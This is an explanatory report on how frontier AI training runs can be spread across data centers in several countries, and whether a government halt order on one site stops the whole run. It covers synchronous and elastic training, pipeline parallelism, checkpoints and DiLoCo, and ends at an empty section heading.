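# Frontier AI training runs spread across data centers in several countries: what a halt order can stop

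## What is a training run, and how can one run span several countries?

A training run is the whole computation that produces one AI model. The model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text well. For the largest language models, this takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised processors (called "chips" below), mostly graphics processing units (GPUs).

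A developer may spread one training run across several smaller data centers, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, put the largest runs of the time at well over 100 megawatts, the demand of about 80,000 households, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 were both trained this way, though neither company has published the distances between the sites. The method doesn't require the data centers to be in the same country.

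Here, a site is one data center or one campus of data centers in a single country, and a multi-country run has sites in two or more countries. A government can send officials to switch off a site on its own soil, but not the run's sites abroad. Whether switching off one site stops the whole run depends on how the sites work together, which depends on what the chips do in each training step.

### The training step

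Training repeats a short cycle, called a training step, hundreds of thousands of times. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an open-source book on training with many GPUs, divides the step into a forward pass, a backward pass and an update.

The step starts with a batch, a slice of the training text. Engineers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and recent runs typically use batches of 4 to 60 million tokens. In the forward pass the model computes, at every position in the batch, a prediction of the next token. Comparing the predictions with the real text gives a single number, the loss, which is large when the predictions are bad. The backward pass then works out the gradient: one number for each weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Last comes the update, which moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.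 In its simplest form the update is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, g_t$$

where $w_t$ stands for all the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient on that step's batch, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number that the developer sets. The next step takes a fresh batch and starts from $w_{t+1}$. Each gradient belongs to the weights that produced it, so in the basic method the steps have to follow one another. More chips can make a step faster or let it cover more text, but they cannot do step 5,000 before step 4,999.

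Most large runs use a more elaborate update rule, Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. These averages are called the optimizer state. A finished model works without them, but a training run that lost them would not resume smoothly.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a model on 14 trillion tokens in batches of about 60 million, which comes to about 230,000 steps for the full run.

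### Why one chip is not enough

Memory is the first obstacle. According to the *Playbook*, training needs about 16 bytes for each weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for Adam's two averages. A model with 1 trillion weights therefore needs 16 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common training GPU, holds 80 gigabytes, so storing these numbers would take 200 of them. The intermediate results that the forward pass saves for the backward pass need additional memory.

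Time is a bigger obstacle than memory to training on a single chip. A run that uses 100,000 chips for 100 days takes 10 million chip-days of computing, so one chip would need more than 27,000 years, even if it had enough memory.

### Two ways of dividing the work between sites

Under data parallelism, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different text. Suppose three sites, A, B and C, take 50, 30 and 20 percent of every batch. Each computes a gradient on its own share, and the sites then combine the results:

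$$g = 0.5\,g_A + 0.3\,g_B + 0.2\,g_C$$

If each site's gradient is an average over its own tokens, this weighted sum equals the gradient that a single machine would have computed on the whole batch, apart from rounding. Every site applies the same update, so the three copies of the model stay identical. No site can make the update until the last gradient has arrived, which makes the training synchronous. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes the chips in such a run as working in lockstep, where one late transfer can leave GPUs idle across the entire job. Low-communication methods instead let sites work alone for many steps and exchange results only occasionally.

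Pipeline parallelism divides the model instead of the text. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. Site A might hold the first half of the stack, B the next 30 percent and C the rest, so no site holds the whole model. In the forward pass, A sends its output (called activations) to B, and B sends its own to C. In the backward pass, the gradients travel the other way. If the whole batch went through at once, A would sit idle while C worked, so engineers cut the batch into small pieces and feed them in one after another, which keeps most of the pipeline busy most of the time.

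Engineers disagree about which of the two suits distant sites. *GeoTrain* (2026) favours the pipeline, on the ground that data crosses between sites only where one block of layers ends and the next begins, whereas data parallelism needs frequent exchanges of gradients. *PowerScale* (2026) comes down on the other side for sites short of power: splitting the model calls for constant, high-bandwidth traffic, while splitting the data does not. (The same paper describes Microsoft's "AI superfactory", a group of linked data centers, as splitting the model.)

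*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of training, gives the size of both loads. The gradient's size is the number of weights times the bytes per number. For 1 trillion weights at 2 bytes each, that is 2 terabytes, whatever the batch size. The activations' size is the number of tokens in the batch times the width of the model (how many numbers represent one token between layers) times the bytes per number. With an assumed width of 16,000 and a batch of 60 million tokens, about 1.9 terabytes cross each boundary going forward, and the same amount comes back. With 4 million tokens, it is 0.13 terabytes each way. The pipeline therefore saves traffic when batches are small, but hardly any when they are very large.

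Distance also matters because it adds delay to every message. Pipeline-parallel sites exchange data throughout each step, and each depends on its neighbour's output, while data-parallel sites need to combine their gradients only once per step. This favours data parallelism over long distances, and developers seem to use it this way. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, part of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, says the usual recipe for a run that outgrows one group of tightly linked chips is to split the model inside each group and use pure data parallelism between groups. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report the same layout at Meta. Each full copy of the model stays inside one building, and only the gradient exchange runs between buildings. A message between buildings takes about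 30 times as long as one between chips in the same rack, even though Meta's buildings are close together. Delays between countries are longer, so data parallelism is more likely there too, though a developer could choose otherwise.

The choice of method matters to anyone who wants to stop the run, because the site in each country has the entire model under data parallelism but only part of it under pipeline parallelism.

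### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, usually with the optimizer state, from which a run can restart. Developers save checkpoints because hardware breaks. According to *FailBench* (2026), Meta's Llama 3 run on about 16,000 GPUs was interrupted more than 400 times in 54 days, or roughly once every three hours. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues put the interval at 18 minutes. Without a checkpoint, a crash that wiped the chips' memory would send the run back to its first step.

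*PHOENIX* (2026) reports that runs at that scale commonly save a checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes at roughly 20 seconds per step. A run that went back to its last checkpoint after every failure would often fail again before it reached the next one, so Meta and others have worked on ways for a run to lose some of its chips without restarting all of them. Those methods also matter a good deal when a run loses all its chips in one country.

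Even smaller runs lose a lot of time to failures. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a goodput of 77.0 percent for a run of 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs. Goodput is the share of time spent on steps that the final model kept. The other 23 percent went to detecting failures, restarting, loading checkpoints and repeating lost work.

When a state orders a halt, switching off the chips stops the computation but doesn't delete the checkpoint, the saved copy of the partly trained model. Anyone who has that copy and enough chips can resume training from it, so the halt may only be a pause.

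### Runs with a coordinator and runs without one

Kryś and colleagues propose separate terms for two kinds of training across many places. In distributed training, a central body directs work on several physically distant pools of chips, and they give GPT-4.5 as an example. In decentralised training, a community of contributors supplies the chips and no central body coordinates them. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion weights trained over ordinary internet connections on volunteers' GPUs on different continents. As of July 2025, no project was fully decentralised, because some server or organisation still did part of the coordinating, but several start-ups were aiming for it.

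The distinction affects how a run can be halted. A fully decentralised run could continue after losing any one participant, and a government would have no obvious recipient for a halt order. Kryś and colleagues discuss the loss of an off-switch only as a problem of decentralised training. The runs at issue here are distributed. They have a coordinator, meaning the software that assigns work to the sites and merges their results, and the people who run it. This seems to make them easier to halt, but the coordinator is in one country and some of the chips are in others, so a government may have power over the chips or the coordinator but not both.

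### Three kinds of halt order

A halt order is a binding instruction from a state to stop training. An order on a site names a facility and requires its operator to shut it down. An order on the developer names a company or a person and requires them to stop the run. An order on the model names a model and forbids anyone under the state's authority from continuing to train it, wherever the chips are.

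Governments and legislators have come near each of these in 2026, but have not yet halted a training run. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed something close to an order on a site. His Amendment NC12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would let a minister direct the shutdown of data centers, or of AI systems in use there, in an emergency. Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the government has since rejected calls for an AI "kill switch". In the United States, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. It would place the duty on the developer, by allowing the Homeland Security Department to order companies to throttle, suspend or shut down their models. The penalty for ignoring a shutdown order would be up to $20 million a day, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office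 in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

The third case was a real order. In June the US government told Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the country. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). The order named models and was addressed to a company, so a single order can be of two kinds at once. It applied to the use of finished models and did not stop any training.

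### A run over three countries

This report uses one hypothetical example throughout. A developer trains a model with 1 trillion weights for 100 days on 100,000 chips, with 50,000 in country A, 30,000 in country B and 20,000 in country C. The developer is headquartered in country A, where the coordinator is also located. At 20 seconds per step and without interruptions, the run would take 432,000 steps.

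On day 60, one of the three countries orders a halt. By the end of that day, the run has completed about 259,000 steps and used 6 million of its 10 million chip-days. An order from A would come from the country that hosts the developer, the coordinator and half the chips, while C hosts only a fifth of the chips. The case leaves open whether the sites divide the text or the model between them, because the order's effect depends on which they divide.

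If the chips in one of the three countries stop, does the whole run stop or only slow down? Either way, can the developer continue with the chips in the other two? Who decides what happens to the checkpoints, when copies may be stored in all three countries?

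## Do frontier training runs already cross borders?

Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta have described training one model in several data centers, or building networks to do it. In those accounts, none of them mentions a frontier run (a run for one of the most capable models of its day) with sites in two countries. The runs that crossed borders trained much smaller models. The example run across countries A, B and C therefore has no known precedent at its size, although engineers have tried most of its parts separately.

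### What the largest developers have disclosed

Google trained its first Gemini models at more than one site. According to Lockwood's online notes on what companies have published about such runs, Google arranged its own chips in groups of 4,096, each with a full copy of the model. It used synchronous data parallelism between the groups, some of which were in different data centers. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a study by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Google split the work for Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings.

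OpenAI spread GPT-4.5 over several clusters because no single cluster had enough computing power, according to chief system architect Amin Tootoonchian, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. A paper on smoothing the power demand of training runs, which Lockwood attributes to OpenAI, describes large synchronous jobs as filling most of one data center, or several data centers "in the same grid". Grids can cross borders (the eastern United States shares one with parts of Canada), but the phrase hardly suggests sites on different continents.

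SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* reported in 2024 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were all moving from one training campus to several. Campuses have grown since then, and at least one frontier run has again fitted into a single site. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 in Abilene, Texas, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said GPT-6 Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. That matches the example run's chip count, and the largest campuses can now hold that many chips.

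Microsoft has the most ambitious plans for linking distant sites. According to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, it announced in November 2025 that it had linked its new data center in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles and five states away. Both are part of its Fairwater family of data centers, which OpenAI also uses to train frontier models. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites supporting one job, and says they are so far apart because of land and power.

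The specifics Microsoft has given about this network are all in the United States. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports more than 120,000 miles of new fibre across the country, and the further Fairwater sites due to join the network are there too. Microsoft also calls the system "planet-scale", and Scott Guthrie, who runs its cloud business, said in a May 2025 speech quoted by Lockwood that the network could combine data centers "around the world" at up to 400 terabits per second. These announcements do not name a finished model that the Atlanta and Wisconsin sites trained together. Mark Russinovich, the technology chief of Microsoft's cloud, said at the time that "nobody's really run into that problem yet", meaning the need to train across regions. According to Lockwood's *MAI 1*, Microsoft trained its own MAI-Base-1, which has 1 trillion weights, as many as the model in the example,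 on 8,192 GPUs at one site.

In its announcement, Microsoft describes the superfactory's GPUs as each training on a slice of the data and then updating the model together. This sounds like data parallelism rather than the split model that *PowerScale* reports, though Microsoft may well combine the two.

Meta has published the most detail. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 in one building and, since Llama 4, has run jobs on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. The buildings divide the text between them. About 11 percent of the traffic passes between buildings, over links with a third to an eighth of the capacity that the chips inside could fill. Ninety-nine percent of messages between buildings arrive within 85 microseconds, and light takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre of fibre, so nearly all of them travel less than 17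 kilometres.

Meta split both the text and the model's weights across the buildings, whereas in simple data parallelism every site has the whole model. Each building fetched the weights it lacked from the others as it needed them. For longer distances, Li and colleagues consider the layout that Salpekar and colleagues use, with a full copy of the model in each building, because it sends less data over the long links. A developer training across countries would have the same reason to prefer full copies.

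Meta expects its next runs to need regions more than 200 kilometres apart, since no single location can power them. Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* reported the same plan. So far, Li and colleagues have tested only a stand-in for distant regions, using clusters joined through up to 500 kilometres of fibre wound on spools. Their results suggest that data parallelism is not always the better method for distant sites. It worked better for dense models, which use all their weights on every token, but splitting the model between buildings was faster for mixture-of-experts models with enough experts. These models use only some of their weights on each token. Adding experts adds weights, which enlarges the gradients that sites must exchange, while the activations passed between layers stay about the same size. MAI-Base-1 is a mixture-of-experts model with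 35 billion of its trillion weights active at a time, so the example run could plausibly use either method.

For now, Meta's gigawatt-scale cluster, Prometheus, is in one town: New Albany, Ohio. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings working as one machine, with about a million planned. Meta used the first phase to train its Muse models. According to Epoch AI, satellite images show the buildings spread along the length of a business park. The network equipment could link sites farther apart. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives capacities of 16 to 48 petabits per second (a petabit is 1,000 terabits) between a pair of regions.

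### Tests over longer distances

NVIDIA has tested synchronous training over about 1,000 kilometres. It ran a model with 340 billion weights on 3,072 GPUs, first in one data center in Chicago and then with half the GPUs in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia. A message took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip. Each site added up its own gradients and sent only the sums to the other, in small pieces, while the chips kept computing. NVIDIA reported that the split run kept over 96 percent of the single-site speed, with the chips working at 49 percent of their theoretical maximum instead of 51. Paris and Berlin are closer together than Chicago and Ashburn, so a run of this scale split between them would face no greater delay if the fibre route were similar. A frontier run would use at least 30 times as many GPUs and probably a larger model.

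*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over much slower links. These carried only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which is roughly what existing internet links between data centers can provide. At 2 bytes per weight, one full exchange of gradients would take between 38 and 96 seconds on such a connection, too long to repeat at every step. Google instead used a low-communication method, and the run finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronisation. The same announcement also reports simulations of eight data centers, in which the required bandwidth falls from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84.

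A test over a still longer distance probably did cross a border. In November 2026, the company Core Automation reported training a model of roughly 32 billion weights on clusters about 9,000 miles apart, joined by a 25-gigabit-per-second link. That distance is more than a third of the way around the Earth, so the clusters must have been in two countries unless one was in a remote overseas territory.

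Community projects such as INTELLECT-1 had crossed borders earlier, and a later one, Covenant-72B, reached 72 billion weights. These runs show that a model can be trained on chips in several jurisdictions. They are weak evidence about frontier runs, because their models are a fourteenth to a hundredth the size of the model in the example.

| Run | Scale | Distance and link | Border crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
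| First Gemini models | Several data centers | Not published | Not known |
| GPT-4.5 | Several clusters | Not published | Not known |
| Llama 4 | Over 100,000 GPUs | Under about 17 km of fibre | None reported |
| GPT-5.5 | One site | Abilene, Texas | No |
| Muse models | Several buildings | New Albany, Ohio | No |
| NVIDIA's test | 340 billion weights, 3,072 GPUs | About 1,000 km | No |
| Google's test | 12 billion weights | Four US regions, 2–5 gigabits per second | No |
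| Core Automation's test | About 32 billion weights | About 9,000 miles, 25 gigabits per second | Almost certainly |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion weights | Several continents, ordinary internet | Yes |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion weights | Several continents, ordinary internet | Yes |

The two "not known" entries matter because developers rarely publish where their training sites are, so a multi-country run could go unreported. But no published account cited here places part of a frontier run in the European Union, the Gulf or South-East Asia. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the fullest discussion of frontier sites abroad, covers the planned Gulf data centers at length but does not mention a run shared between one of them and a US site.

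### Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt run

Epoch AI worked out on paper whether the largest training runs could spread over thousands of kilometres. Companies might want 10 gigawatts for one run by the end of the decade, more than the largest power plant in the United States can supply. Epoch AI therefore picked 23 gas-fired plants in the eastern half of the country, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and imagined a data center beside each one, all joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre.

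Together the sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs. The hypothetical run would take 100 days to train a model with 72 trillion weights on 2,000 trillion tokens. Larger batches would mean fewer exchanges between sites, but above the critical batch size they add little to what the model learns. Epoch AI extrapolated from published research to put that size at 1.1 billion tokens, which gives about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. The study allows a quarter of a second per step for exchanging gradients, which would lengthen the run by at most 5 percent even if no exchange overlapped with computing.

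The time for one exchange has two parts:

$$t = \frac{d}{v} + \frac{16N}{B}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the network, $v$ the speed of light in fibre (about 200,000 kilometres per second), $N$ the number of weights, 16 the number of bits sent per weight, and $B$ the capacity of each link in bits per second. The first part is 24 milliseconds. With links of 6 petabits per second, the second is about 190 milliseconds, so the total stays within the limit.

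Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fibre and $120 million for switches. That is a minor expense next to the data centers, which would cost around $90 billion to build, and the racks of chips, which would cost about another $150 billion. Meta's figures for its own equipment are about three to eight times as high as the study's link speed of 6 petabits per second, which sounded extreme when the study appeared.

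All 23 sites are in one country, and the price is based on digging trenches beside American highways. Epoch AI puts the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, at 200 terabits per second, a thirtieth of what its ten-gigawatt run needs. On that cable alone, one exchange for the 72-trillion-weight model would take almost 6 seconds, longer than the computing for a whole training step. An ocean would therefore be a serious obstacle to the run, at least with synchronous training and today's cables.

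The example run is far less demanding. Its model has 1 trillion weights and its steps last 20 seconds, so 5 percent of a step is one second. Signals would take only a tenth of a second to cross a network 20,000 kilometres long. Sending the data in the remaining 0.9 seconds would require links of about 18 terabits per second, a little under a tenth of MAREA's capacity. That is a lot of bandwidth to rent, but the three sites could train in lockstep even with an ocean between them.

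On a cheap connection of 5 gigabits per second, by contrast, each exchange would take 53 minutes, so the sites would need a low-communication method. If they exchanged results every 500 steps, say, they would compute for 2.8 hours between exchanges, and the transfer could run in the background. The developer in the example could therefore technically train across several countries either by renting a lot of undersea capacity or by exchanging results less often. Nobody has demonstrated either method across borders with a trillion-weight model.

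### Reasons to cross a border, and reasons not to

Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networking products to link regions because of the same power shortage that leads developers to use several sites, according to Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*. But the shortage alone is not a reason to use several countries. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the US grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centers if they cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year when demand peaks. The hypothetical ten-gigawatt run would use less than a seventh of that.

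Other countries can offer speed, money and less opposition. In the United States, a new connection of 200 megawatts or more can take over 55 months to get through the grid operators' queue. Some counties have suspended data center construction, and Brookings reports that statewide bans are advancing in some legislatures. Other governments advertise abundant energy, quick permits and subsidies. Gulf states also have capital to invest in AI companies, and in May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The advantage abroad is easy to overstate, because the United States is currently among the fastest countries at getting power to a new site, according to Brookings.

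National investment deals don't necessarily produce multi-country runs either. A Gulf data center could run existing models for users, or train a model by itself. A training run would cross borders only if the developer wanted to train the same model on chips at home and abroad at the same time.

Companies may be more likely to train across borders to use spare chips. They already have data centers in many countries, partly because a finished model answers faster when it runs near its users, and some of those chips are free at night, when demand from users falls. Douillard presents low-communication training as a way to use idle computing power wherever it is, and Google's method can combine chips of different generations in one run. A company that did this would not need to build a new site or lay new cable. If a frontier run crosses a border soon, it could well start with a main site at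 home and spare chips abroad, although Google has so far reported only the test inside the United States.

One reason to keep a training run in one country is that single sites are growing. In Epoch AI's study, 300 megawatts is enough for about 110,000 GPUs. The Fairwater site in Wisconsin already has 369 megawatts for its computers, and Epoch AI projects 2,263 megawatts in 2028. One such campus could hold all 100,000 chips of the example run, so its developer wouldn't need to cross borders. Epoch AI expects most companies to fill the largest sites they can get and to spread a run only when they have no other option, which it thinks will happen above roughly 10 gigawatts.

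Spreading a run also makes it harder to manage. Every long link can fail, and checkpointing and scheduling become more complicated. Permits are a burden even between American states, and a second country would add another set of regulators. A single campus is also more flexible, since a new training method might need more communication than distant sites can handle.

Security may be the strongest objection to training across borders. In a data-parallel run with full copies, every country hosts the entire model before the developer has released it. Brookings lists foreign intelligence services and insiders among those who might steal the model or sabotage the site. Lawfare warns that a company that picks a data center in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur on price alone could lose far more in stolen intellectual property than it saves, and notes that US regulators have no jurisdiction there. Data centers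 are also at risk of physical attack. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East, cutting power and setting off fire suppression systems that caused water damage.

The developer can't decide alone how to split a run across countries, because the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips. US policy researchers want to keep most of the computing power at home. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended building secure data centers with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but with safeguards to stop either country from overtaking the United States. A foreign site that depends on US approval for its chips is more likely to have a minor share of a run, like country C in the example, than half of it.

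For now, developers seem to have more reason to keep a training run in one country, especially if they are American. The United States dominates AI data center construction, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026), and its biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide. (Lawfare reports that most data center construction is overseas, but that may include ordinary data centers.) Developers in smaller countries have less room to expand at home, so they might have to spread a training run across borders at a size that an American company could still handle domestically.

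Brookings also objects that a host government may have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change how it operates, and that even close allies of the United States may use such powers in ways Washington dislikes. A developer with sites in countries A, B and C must deal with three governments, any of which might order the site in its territory to shut down.

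## Does stopping one site stop the whole run?

Stopping one site usually stops the whole run at first. In the standard way of training a large model, no chip can update the model until every site has sent its results, so losing one site stops the others within about one training step. The run stays stopped until engineers, or software they have prepared, rearrange it to work without the missing site.

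Newer designs shorten the automatic stop, and one can remove it. To compare them, suppose the example run's 100,000 chips form ten groups of 10,000, with five groups in country A, three in B and two in C. Under data parallelism, each group holds a full copy of the model. At the end of day 60, one country cuts the power to its chips without warning.

### Synchronous data parallelism

If C's chips shut down, the 80,000 chips in A and B finish computing their own gradients and then wait for C's, which never arrive. Within about 20 seconds, all 80,000 are idle. C has only a fifth of the run's chips, but losing them stops the run as completely as losing A's half would.

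The software can't simply leave C out. Salpekar and colleagues explain that the programs that carry data between GPUs usually need a full list of participants when the job starts, and changing the list means setting up the connections again. OpenAI reports that a single network failure often used to crash a training job and force a restart from a checkpoint. Its newer network protocol avoids many of these crashes by sending data along other paths. During one recent frontier run, OpenAI's engineers rebooted four switches without coordinating with the training teams. But rerouting doesn't help when a site loses power, because the site then has no gradient to send.

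Meta needed up to 10 minutes to restart a run on about 98,000 GPUs, even with spare GPUs on standby to replace broken ones. Setting up the connections took about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs, and the first step after a restart could take several minutes. A few spares can't replace the 20,000 chips in C, so the developer would also have to set up the run for 80,000 chips and divide the text differently. That could take much longer than 10 minutes if nobody had prepared for it.

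An order that only slows one site would also slow the others. If C had to run its chips at half speed, its part of each step would take 40 seconds instead of 20, and A and B would wait for it every time. The developer could fix this by giving C less text to process.

### Elastic training

Elastic training is synchronous training in which the software can drop failed chips and continue with the rest. Google used it for Gemini 2.5, which it trained with synchronous data parallelism on groups of 8,960 chips in several data centers. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) reports that hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Each time, the system lost tens of seconds, then continued with fewer chips. Without elasticity, it would have waited 10 minutes or more for healthy machines.

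Meta's version can lose a full copy of the model and continue the run with the remaining copies. If a copy stops responding, the others wait 60 seconds, three times the length of a normal step, before they count it as failed. A shared service then identifies the copies that still work. Some chips may have received the complete gradient before the failure and others not, so a lead GPU in each surviving copy checks whether the rest finished the exchange. If all of them did, the copy updates its weights. Otherwise it discards the gradient and repeats the step.

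In a test, Salpekar and colleagues killed one of 12 copies of a model training on about 98,000 GPUs in four buildings. The whole run stalled for about three minutes and then continued with the other 11 copies. A software bug caused 45 seconds of the delay, and a system for preventing sudden changes in power use caused another 45. Meta later found solutions to both and expected a stall of about a minute and a half, but had not yet repeated the test at full scale.

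If the example run worked this way, an order from C would interrupt it for a few minutes at most. Eight of the ten groups would then continue without anyone at the developer making a decision, or seven if the order came from B. Both losses would be larger than the one Meta tested, though, and elasticity is not fully reliable even for ordinary failures. In Google's run, the rare cases in which it didn't work took up about 3 percent of the total time.

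Elasticity also lets a lost copy rejoin the run by fetching the current weights from a healthy one. In Meta's test, this held up the run for about 100 seconds. The software cannot distinguish a halt order from a broken power supply. If C's order only cut the power for a day, C's chips might rejoin automatically when the power returned, so the order would have to forbid rejoining too.

All this requires the surviving sites to hold a full copy of the model. In the layout that Li and colleagues describe for Meta's runs since Llama 4, each building holds only part of the weights, so losing a building would also remove part of the model from the chips' memory. The other buildings would have to reload that part from a checkpoint.

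### Pipeline parallelism

When the sites divide the model's layers, losing any one of them stops training. In the earlier split, A holds the first layers, B the middle ones and C the last. If C halts, A and B can push a few more pieces of the batch forward, but only C can turn their output into predictions and compute the loss, so no gradients come back and training stops. If A halts, B and C receive no input. If B halts, C receives no input and A receives no gradients.

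A milder form of this dependence appears in normal operation. Palak, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving training time and GPU utilization in geo-distributed language model training*, ran a pipeline on six GPUs under conditions that imitated three distant data centers. The GPUs holding the last layers sat idle while data from the earlier layers crossed the slow links. *GeoPipe* (2025) describes a way to hide more of this delay by computing while data is in transit, tested on 64 Huawei chips in three data centers. Better scheduling can compensate for a slow site, but it can't replace the work of a site that has stopped.

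To resume, the developer has to restore the lost layers somewhere else. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, compare three ways to do it:

- The run can load the layers from a checkpoint.
- Each machine can keep a spare copy of the next machine's layers and do that machine's forward computations as well as its own.
- The run can fill the gap with a weighted average of the neighbouring layers. This is the paper's own method. It relies on the fact that neighbouring layers do partly similar work, and the result is only an approximation.

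The averaging method worked for models of up to 1.5 billion weights, in tests that simulated distant locations on a single machine with eight GPUs. But neither averaging nor spare copies can recover several neighbouring blocks of layers at once. A site with a fifth of a very large model would hold many neighbouring blocks, so the developer would need a checkpoint to recover them.

If all the chips were H100s, even the 20,000 in country C would have about a hundred times the memory needed to store the model and its training state. Any one of the three countries could therefore store the whole model if it had a copy of the layers it was missing.

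### How long one exchange takes

All the designs so far exchange data at every step, so they need fast links between sites. At 5 gigabits per second, the example's 2 terabytes of gradients (16 trillion bits) take 53 minutes to send, while the computing for one step takes 20 seconds. A run that exchanged gradients at every step over this link would take 44 years instead of 100 days. Exchanging data only once every 500 steps, or 10,000 seconds of computing, would add about a third to the training time, or nothing if the transfers ran in the background.

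| Link speed | Time to send 2 terabytes | Compared with one step | Compared with 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 gigabits per second | 53 minutes | 160 times as long | 32% |
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 8 times as long | 1.6% |
| 1 terabit per second | 16 seconds | 80% | 0.16% |
| 18 terabits per second | 0.9 seconds | 4% | 0.01% |

According to Palak and colleagues, most links between data centers carry a few hundred gigabits to a few terabits per second. A developer with several terabits per second could train synchronously, while one with a few hundred gigabits would lose much of its computing time.

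The table is slightly optimistic, because the sites have to add up their gradients and share the result as well as send them. In the usual method, the sites form a ring and pass partial sums around it. Palak and colleagues give the time for this as

$$t = \frac{4P(N-1)}{N \cdot B}$$

where $P$ is the number of weights, $N$ the number of participants in the ring, and $B$ the link speed in bytes per second. With three sites, this is a third longer than the simple estimate, so an exchange at 5 gigabits per second would take 71 minutes.

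### DiLoCo

The best-known method for exchanging results less often is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *DiLoCo* (2023). Training proceeds in rounds, and all participants start each round with the same weights. Each then trains alone on its own text for $H$ steps, called inner steps, using a normal update rule. $H$ was 500 in the main experiments.

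By the end of the round, the participants' copies of the model have drifted apart. Each participant works out how far its weights have moved by subtracting the new ones from the old. This difference is its outer gradient. The method averages the outer gradients of all $M$ participants:

$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \left( \theta^{(t-H)} - \theta_m^{(t)} \right)$$

Here $\theta^{(t-H)}$ stands for the shared weights at the start of the round and $\theta_m^{(t)}$ for participant $m$'s weights at the end. A second update rule, the outer optimizer, applies the average to the shared weights:

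$$\theta^{(t)} = \text{OuterOpt}\left(\theta^{(t-H)}, \Delta^{(t)}\right)$$

The simplest outer optimizer subtracts $\Delta^{(t)}$ from the old weights, which gives the average of the participants' new weights. Google's researchers got better results from a rule that also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. All participants then receive the new shared weights and begin the next round.

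*Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) points out that each DiLoCo exchange moves as much data as one exchange in ordinary data parallelism. DiLoCo moves less data overall because its exchanges happen hundreds of times less often. In the original DiLoCo experiments, with eight participants and a model of 150 million weights, the method predicted text slightly better than synchronous training with the same amount of computing.

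DiLoCo still waits for every site, because each new round needs an average over all $M$ participants. But the other sites don't stall until the next exchange. In the example, the sites exchange every 500 steps, and day 60 ends 200 steps into a round. If C shut down then, A and B would train for another 300 steps, or 100 minutes, before they stalled. If C shut down just after an exchange, the worst case for the halting country, they would continue for 2.8 hours. The version in *Eager Updates* would probably add another round to that, since it lets the sites start the next round while the exchange is still under way.

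Leaving out a missing participant is mathematically easy, because the developer only has to average over the ones that remain. Douillard and colleagues report that the method still works well when participants drop out. But the basic algorithm has no rule for deciding that a participant has gone, so someone has to add one or intervene manually.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

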